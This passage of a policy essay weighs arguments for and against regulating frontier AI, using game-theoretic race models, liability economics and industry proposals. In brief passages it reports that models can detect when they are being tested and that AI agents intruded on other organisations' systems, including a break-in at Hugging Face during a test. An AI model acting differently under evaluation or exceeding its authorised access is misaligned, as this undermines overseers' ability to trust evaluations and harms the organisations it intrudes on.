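which simplifies to d ≥ ½. Reasonably patient firms could therefore keep testing without a law, but only if each can see whether the other has cheated.

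Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading model is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can last. Two firms that are level with each other, and with safety research, gain from joint restraint only if

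h ≥ (1 − g) × k

Here h is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and k is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both go at full speed. If k is 10% and g is one half, restraint lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both firms would then prefer to race at any yearly risk below 5%, a threshold most of the public would surely consider intolerable. The firms accept this much risk because, in the model, they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

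The case for regulation is less straightforward in these results than in the one-round game. If the danger is great enough and both firms recognise it, they will hold back without a law. A law would make the most difference where the risk is too low to deter the firms but still high for everyone else, or in the middle range, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

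*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

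Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount x.

- Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains xse/μ.
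- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by x. This costs the team x/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

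| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If skill matters enough, this effect outweighs the danger added by more rivals. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

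A more surprising result is that the teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. If they all know each other's capabilities, a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay ahead. This is usually worse than each team knowing only its own capabilities, though the order can reverse when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

A legal minimum would work well in this model. If every team had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%. If all teams stayed at the minimum, each would give up the same 0.9 points, so the most capable team would still win. But the model has a single prize, each team chooses only once, and precautions always slow a team down, whereas AI companies sell competing products year after year. Nobody has measured μ or e for these companies. The percentages illustrate how a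 race can erode safety and are not forecasts.

Other evidence on races supports the same conclusion but is limited. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a model in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often and also responded to their opponent's last move. That fits the theory, though playing a simple game is very different from making decisions on a company's board.

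Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, firms find it harder to sustain restraint when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish each other later, so seeing what a rival is doing also discourages cheating.

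So the effect of a transparency law depends partly on who receives the information. SB 53 requires companies to send a state office a confidential summary about their internal use of models. A leading company can't learn from its rivals' summaries how close they are, but it also gets no reassurance that they are holding back.

### Some harms are permanent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually fix or withdraw it, but it can't withdraw copies of the weights that other people hold. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Thieves could also steal a model before its release, so a check at release may come too late.

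This is the main reason supporters don't want to rely on lawsuits and repairs after harm has occurred. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can use prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Prediction can be good enough to act on, as it was in that case, but physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands future AI models. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is.

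### What would break the argument

Companies might have enough reason to test without a law. In the two-firm game, suppose a firm that skips tests loses 3 because customers and employees leave. Skipping then earns 5 when the other firm tests and 1 when it doesn't, so both firms test voluntarily. Any reputational loss above 2 has this effect, as long as outsiders can tell which firm skipped.

Market demand for safety could be strong and still do little to reduce catastrophic risks. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer medical errors, but it has much less reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

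An insurer could charge more to cover a firm that skips tests, and Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance incentives as a way to make companies take account of public safety. But the insurer would need to know how well each firm tests, and the premium won't fully reflect the worst losses if they exceed what any insurer can pay.

The strongest objection to the competition argument is that the tests may not reduce harm. Suppose testing costs each firm 1 and prevents nothing. Two firms that test would then earn 3 each instead of 4, and a law requiring the tests would hurt both without helping anyone. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them. The competition argument supports compulsory tests only if they catch at least some problems, though they don't have to catch them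 all to be worthwhile.

### What supporters ask for

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop and enforce safety standards and to require developers to register and report. They wanted to reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. They also warned that premature rules could lock in bad requirements, slow safety research and strengthen established companies. Bommasani and colleagues asked for less, supporting public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting in principle but arguing for no particular bill.

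State legislators from both parties have tried to require disclosure from AI developers. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote SB 53, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a 2026 Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for much more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones, and transparency was a way to gather evidence first. He argues that the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview ended that period, and that it is time for "more serious and binding regulation", with the Federal Aviation Administration as the example. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological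 weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which counts as small under the state laws. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's risk report and say whether it disagreed. To limit political abuse, one option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and only by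 going to court.

Amodei's company would have to obey these rules, which gives his proposal some credibility. But the company competes with firms that might find the rules harder to meet, so his support doesn't show that the rules are good for anyone else.

ARI would give the government a larger role. Its blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, whereas the current state laws let each company choose its own. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. They would work much as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. Companies would also file confidential reports every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and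 report major changes within four business days.

For emergencies, ARI proposes an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The limit in the FRONTIER Act is 45 days. ARI's whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Neither ARI nor Anthropic would give companies immunity from lawsuits in return for compliance.

ARI says the required level of safety should never fall from one review to the next, although technical requirements could relax as safety science improves. This conflicts with Amodei's experience. He warns that under a fixed list, requirements that matter little can easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary policies. A regulator that could add requirements but had trouble removing them would probably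 make the same mistake on a larger scale. The nine-year limit would help, but AI could change a lot in that time.

### Whether the lack of rules is the main danger

All these arguments support some minimum requirements. Some supporters make the much stronger claim that the absence of requirements is the main source of risk from advanced AI, but a good law doesn't depend on that claim.

Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 2%, divided equally among four sources: careless development and release, theft of models, misuse of openly released models, and use by governments. The expected harm is then $20 billion a year. A rule that halves only the first source prevents one eighth of that, or $2.5 billion a year. The rule is worth having if it costs less than $2.5 billion a year, even though three quarters of the danger comes from the other sources.

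The stronger claim requires evidence about how large the other sources are. Theft is hard to classify, because a thief ignores the law but a legal minimum for security might have stopped the theft. Openly released models are a clearer problem for the claim. Duties on the original developer can affect whether it publishes the weights, but they do little about copies already in circulation or models from countries without such duties. Anderljung and colleagues call open release a potentially important public good, so preventing it would also have a drawback.

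These rules largely don't cover government use. Amodei worries about drone armies that obey unlawful orders and about AI surveillance of whole populations. To address these risks, he proposes limits on the state, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. Safety tests for developers would do little to stop a government from misusing a model that works as intended. Neither Amodei nor ARI estimates how much of the total risk comes from each of these sources, and without such an estimate the stronger claim remains unproven.

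## The case for regulatory caution

Most advocates of regulatory caution accept that AI can do serious harm. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, calls it obviously risky, like electricity, aviation and teenage drivers. He finds it harder to determine where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule acts at that point. Other advocates doubt that regulators know enough, expect companies to shape the rules, or fear how officials would use their power. These arguments support different policies. Someone who distrusts officials may want a precise statute, while someone who trusts the courts may want no new statute.

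### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the idea that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop the experiment, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to show that the product is safe.

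In testimony at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" model with America's "try-first" one. He attributed American leadership in computing to decisions in the 1990s that let digital technology be "born free".

Thierer's principle makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats. Claude Mythos Preview looks like such a threat because of its cyber capabilities, so his own principle could justify a rule for it. The history is also hard to interpret, because the United States in the 1990s had deep capital markets and leading universities as well as light internet rules, and their effects can't be separated by experiment.

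### Nobody has defined a safe model

In June and July 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Both later reached the public. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". An official who has to approve models without a standard can only guess, and will probably guess cautiously, because the public blames regulators for disasters more readily than for delays.

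Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of this argument. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform the world as electricity did, but over decades and under human control. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they say policymakers must adapt to effects they can't foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

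Ignorance about what makes an AI system safe is a much stronger objection to requiring approval before release than to requiring disclosure. A regulator needs a safety standard to refuse a release, but not to make a company publish its test results. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, and disclosure is one way to reduce it.

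Experts can also underestimate change. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock concede that regulating AI effectively will be unusually difficult. But they point out that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

### Losses that nobody sees

A delayed AI model, like a delayed drug, has victims nobody can identify, such as a patient who would have been diagnosed earlier or a hospital that would have fixed its software before an attack. Swanson warns in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* that a bureaucratic safety mindset could endanger "trillions in near-term investment and tens of trillions in long-term gains".

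In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Officials worried that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. Encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping, a benefit that any estimate at the time could easily have missed.

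But the trillions Swanson cites are what companies plan to invest and what the economy might gain from AI, and no particular rule would cost close to that much. Publishing a safety framework, for instance, needn't delay a model.

The "normal technology" view also weakens the argument that delaying new models does harm. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks separate a new capability from its effects on the economy. If hospitals need years to reorganise around AI and can start with existing models, they should lose little by waiting a month for the newest one. The loss would be greater in cybersecurity, where a defender might use a new model the day it is released.

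### Rules that keep growing

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this ratchet argument to attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. Rivals catch up within months, so a government that wants to maintain control has to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop.

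California provides some evidence for the ratchet, since its leaders wanted a much heavier law less than a year after SB 53 took effect. By 18 November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom had called for emergency shutdown orders and a power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors. The governor-elect promised to start work on the recommendations in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

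The proposals may have been a response to new evidence, though, since they followed a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development. Governments also loosen rules. Courts and the executive branch rolled back the encryption controls, and Colorado's legislature voted to delay the state's AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions, as Thierer mentions.

Opposing every rule could also lead to worse rules. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks regulation is inevitable and delay will only make it worse. A law with an expiry date would address the regulatory ratchet more directly than no law would.

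### Regulatory capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic source for the claim that industries obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because they have more reason than the public to pay attention to the rules. Suppose that each year a rule brings three companies a total of $2 billion and costs 300 million people $10 each. The public loses $3 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company gains about $670 million and can afford lobbyists, while few citizens would spend a day fighting over $10.

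Stigler listed what industries seek from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and help fixing prices. He tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers relied more on trucks and where trucks competed less with railways. Leading AI companies would most obviously benefit from barriers to startups and restrictions on open models, which customers can use instead of the companies' paid services.

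Compliance costs can create a barrier for smaller companies even if nobody intends it. Thierer quotes a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". For example, a fixed cost of $10 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025, in response to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote. He held the company mainly responsible for state regulation that he said was damaging startups. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from Neil Chilson's newsletter Out of Control, quotes the charge and suggests that the June 2026 restrictions might even help Anthropic by setting a precedent for the licensing it wants. Chilson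 is a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission.

In September 2026, Sacks responded to calls for slower progress from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In his reply, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the two companies to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused them of wanting evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police their competitors. In November, the MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so the charge no longer comes only from opponents of regulation.

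The scope of these laws is the best evidence against the charge that companies support them to burden smaller rivals. Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 by pointing out that SB 53 uses a revenue test to exempt smaller companies from its main duties. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require continuing outside verification only of the very largest developers.

Thresholds don't remove the problem entirely, because a successful challenger will eventually cross them. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan commentary, warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could hold back growing companies. It also notes that the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to check the verifier market every year for barriers to entry. Stout worries that the companies verifiers assess also pay them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies.

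Industry pressure has also weakened rules. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft order that would have let companies voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release, with no penalties or licensing. The White House still cancelled the signing in May, after Sacks phoned hours beforehand to pass on objections from Silicon Valley. The order President Trump signed in June reduced the maximum to 30 days. New York's final RAISE Act also dropped the third-party audits included in an earlier version, though it is less clear who was responsible.

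Stigler's theory fits these events too, because an industry with enough influence to obtain a rule can also block one. The industry's members also don't all want the same thing. Some industry groups opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, as did civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The capture argument is therefore a good reason to check who gains from each clause, but it does little to show that having no law is neutral.

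Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily has another weakness. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly, as he says, each would lose business by slowing down alone.

### Power over models in government hands

The government gave its critics two strong examples in 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to give up those limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Mounk notes in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the government usually reserves this label for firms such as Huawei. A federal judge voided the designation in August, but a second one was still before an appeals court.

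On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch the models off for everyone, and the shutdown lasted 19 days. Londoño says the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but thinks this was worse, because an agency set up by Congress would at least have to give its reasons and allow an appeal. Officials could also use the power to block models to control speech, by punishing a company for its models' output.

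However, officials did all this without a frontier safety statute. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Executive Order 14409, signed in June, explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, yet Londoño calls the result a licensing system in disguise. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* blames the voluntary system for this improvised control and proposes mandatory review instead. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

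Clear rules could limit this discretion. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish the thresholds and deadlines for its reviews, even if it keeps its tests secret. The government has published thresholds before, in export rules that stated which encryption key lengths they covered. Londoño and Chilson also want Congress to write a statute with clear standards. But a new statute adds to the government's power unless it also stops the government from using its existing powers for the same purpose. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say their bill would do so for imminent catastrophic risks.

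### Regulating uses and access

Thierer would regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development largely alone. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the email. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. He would have Congress override state rules for frontier models but let states enforce these general laws, which also cover harmful uses of small models that rules based on a compute threshold would miss.

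Stout would look at who has access to dangerous capabilities. Companies could watch for unusual patterns of use. He suggests considering identity checks, like those banks must perform, for customers who want the most sensitive tools. The government would also set clear rules against specific kinds of misuse.

Both approaches work best when a developer sells access to a model on its own servers. Identity checks can't screen someone who has already downloaded the model, and they don't help when the developer is the user. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, lists 2026 incidents in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, so there was no customer to check.

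A government can also combine the approaches. Aviation law, for example, covers the approval of new aircraft, their maintenance and the people who fly them, according to an article in Lawfare. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes laws that cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House and became the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan.

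### Spreading defensive AI

Models that help attackers find weaknesses also help defenders fix them. Stout argues that defensive AI has to spread to many firms and eventually to individuals, and that relying on a few licensed verifiers could slow that spread. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to the systems they test.

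Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions on access gain a few months at most, because open models soon catch up. They would instead focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their proposals include rewards for people who report software flaws, security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

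A few months can still be valuable. Suppose criminals need one week to exploit a new model and hospitals need ten weeks to repair their systems with it. If everyone gets the model at once, the hospitals are exposed for nine weeks. Giving the hospitals the model eight weeks early cuts that to one week. Anthropic tried something like this when it withheld Mythos from general release and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition to strengthen cyber defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

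They also admit that the US government has neglected resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies. Third Way puts the yearly budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models at $15 million. It would be risky to give up restrictions in exchange for a defence that nobody has yet paid for.

### Liability after the fact

The main alternative to new rules is to let victims sue. Sacks says AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a serious cyberattack. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offers a standard way to assess this claim in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identifies four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will control a risk better.

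Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more than regulators about the danger and the cost of precautions, and developers usually do know more about their own models. But Thierer mentions in his testimony that federal officials have classified intelligence relevant to AI safety, so the government may know more than a developer about which foreign groups are trying to build a weapon.

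Regulation becomes more attractive when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work when money can make up for a loss, which it can't after an existential catastrophe. Even Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation in November 2026 wouldn't ensure that it could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, because a valuation reflects investors' hopes for future profits, and those hopes would collapse as the claims arrived.

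Lawsuits also deter less when a company might escape them. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and a court may decide that the criminals alone are responsible. Records of use can help if the model ran on the developer's servers, but there may be none if the attacker downloaded it. The expected cost to the developer of an accident is

a × min(L, W)

Here a is the chance that victims win, L is their loss and W is the most the company can pay. If a is 25% and W is $200 billion, a $20 billion cyberattack costs the company an expected $5 billion, a quarter of the harm. A $1 trillion disaster costs it an expected $50 billion, only a twentieth of the harm. A court could correct the incentive by awarding four times the loss, but while the company could pay the resulting $80 billion for the cyberattack, it could not pay $4 trillion for the disaster.

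Shavell's remaining condition is administrative cost. Courts spend money mainly after something goes wrong, whereas regulators and compliance staff cost money every year, so liability is usually cheaper when accidents are rare. Liability's advantage is smaller for frontier AI because regulators have so few developers to supervise.

The conditions favour liability for ordinary, traceable harms and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell concluded that a complete solution should use both. Disclosure can also help a lawsuit, because victims can compare a company's published safety framework with what it did. Sacks fears that regulatory approval would replace product liability. That is a reasonable objection to proposals that offer certified firms legal protection, as Stout says some verification schemes do, but not to Anthropic's proposal or ARI's, which offer none.

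### What advocates of caution accept

Several of these writers accept some form of disclosure, and most want Congress to pass something.

| Holder | Position on disclosure or a new law | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Open to "light-touch" federal rules, possibly including transparency duties; would displace state frontier laws | September 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accept transparency and auditing duties, and legal protection for safety research | May 2026 on regulation; August 2026 on AI research |
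| Londoño | Wants a statute limited to significant risks | November 2026 |
| Chilson | Wants a federal statute with clear standards, under civilian control | June 2026 |
| Stout | Prefers narrow rules against misuse; doubts licensed verifiers | May 2026 |
| Trump administration | Voluntary review before release; no mandatory licensing | September 2026 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the supporters of minimum requirements. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they object to aggressive safety laws such as the one Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 on early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence fits their earlier view that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

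The summer's incidents don't appear to have persuaded anyone in this group to support licensing, though Stout's and Chilson's statements predate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Thierer seems to have become more worried about government. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attack the Sanders-Casar bill, whose penalties include prison sentences of up to 20 years. Londoño wanted a statute more urgently after the June shutdown, but because of the government's actions rather than the models' behaviour. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño still favours light regulation and expects the threat of a presidential veto to help produce it.

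The administration changed more in practice than any of the writers did. Its July 2025 Action Plan aimed to remove "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. Its March 2026 framework for Congress also proposed grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praised the framework but objected to the subsidies as interference in the market. Three months later, the administration was deciding who could use Anthropic's models.

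In September Trump nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing in part that the United States must stay ahead of China. At the end of the month, six AI and chip companies signed safety commitments at the White House, none of them legally binding.

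## Positions outside the two main camps

Some writers and companies want governments to gather information and expertise now and write detailed rules later. Other people think publishing a safety framework is too weak a response to a technology that might escape human control, and want the law to slow or ban parts of AI development.

### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but become able to impose good ones quickly. They assume that AI could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can yet say what it will do or how best to govern it. They also expect its military uses to force governments to oversee it eventually. Agencies need years to hire experts and set up secure channels for information, so a government that waits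 for proof of danger will start too late.

Winter and Bullock propose that developers publish what they safely can and report the rest confidentially to a federal agency. They doubt that most states can protect or use such reports, which is a problem for the state laws, which send confidential risk summaries to state offices. They also propose funding government testing, protecting whistleblowers outside safety teams, and creating a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies.

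Winter and Bullock dispute C in the inequality from the first section, arguing that some measures reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. For example, they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though some asked for changes. The estimate leaves out the cost of the tests that the emails would summarise. That omission matters little for companies that run those tests anyway, but more for a new entrant. Winter and Bullock concede that audits would cost more than reports.

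Preparation can be worth paying for even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to bring a 5% yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and that a good rule would halve that risk. In the dangerous case, each year without the rule costs an expected $25 billion. If preparing now brings the rule forward by three years, it saves an expected $75 billion in that case, or $7.5 billion after allowing for the 90% chance that the danger never appears. That is 500 times the yearly budget that Third Way cites for the federal testing centre. It still limits how much preparation is worth, whereas Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money".

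A government with more capacity to regulate may use it too soon or for the wrong purpose. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously, so they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies and deliberately leave out new emergency powers. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models weakens both answers. White House supervision would not have helped, because the executive branch caused the shutdown, and neither would withholding new powers, because it used an export-control power it already had. A government that learns of a danger but has no suitable power to address it may well use an existing power that is poorly suited to it.

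Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled by writers who agree that catastrophic risks need targeted rules but oppose each actual bill. This criticism doesn't apply to Winter and Bullock on disclosure, because they support the state transparency laws until a federal one replaces them. For heavier duties, they suggest rules that take effect when a specified event occurs. But they don't name the event, so a government could follow their advice and keep postponing those rules.

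### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main task for now is to find out how large the risks are. They object that most laws decide whom to cover by the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by learning to reason at length before it answered. Much of its ability came from the computing power it used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at maths and coding, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

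Even the count of training operations can be disputed. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point. Two states could reasonably disagree about whether to count those operations, and the same model would then be above the threshold in one state and below it in the other.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Such a test could cover company B from the earlier example, which trains a powerful model but has too little revenue to count as large. The law could also address risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. They leave open how strict the duties should be. In effect, they want a higher q for the same C, by aiming the duties at the right companies.

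Their approach works only as long as dangerous models are expensive. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system, while California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million. A final run is only part of a company's research budget, so a threshold for the whole budget is harder to stay below than one for a single model's cost. But if AI makes research much cheaper, a small laboratory could eventually build something dangerous on a budget below any sensible threshold.

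### What Google and OpenAI want

Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the company's proposal in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. Under the proposal, an independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight would set safety standards for frontier models and verify audits. For widely used applications, governments would adapt existing laws on matters such as child safety and copyright.

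The audits would be voluntary, and Google says this system would keep people safe without impeding progress, so it also disputes C. But a voluntary audit does nothing about a company that declines one, unless customers, insurers or investors punish it for declining. In the two-firm game, each firm would still earn more by skipping the tests. Google would gain influence over the standards and keep the final decision on its own releases.

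OpenAI proposed stronger duties in its June 2026 blueprint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reprints the blueprint and examines each provision. OpenAI wants Congress to build on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, and then preempt state rules on the same risks. Once the federal testing centre, CAISI, had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

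Khan's main criticism is that the most important duties depend on an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement and on a real pool of qualified auditors, neither of which exists. OpenAI also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the idea. Congress could enact preemption quickly and then wait years for the rest, leaving no working state or federal rules in the meantime.

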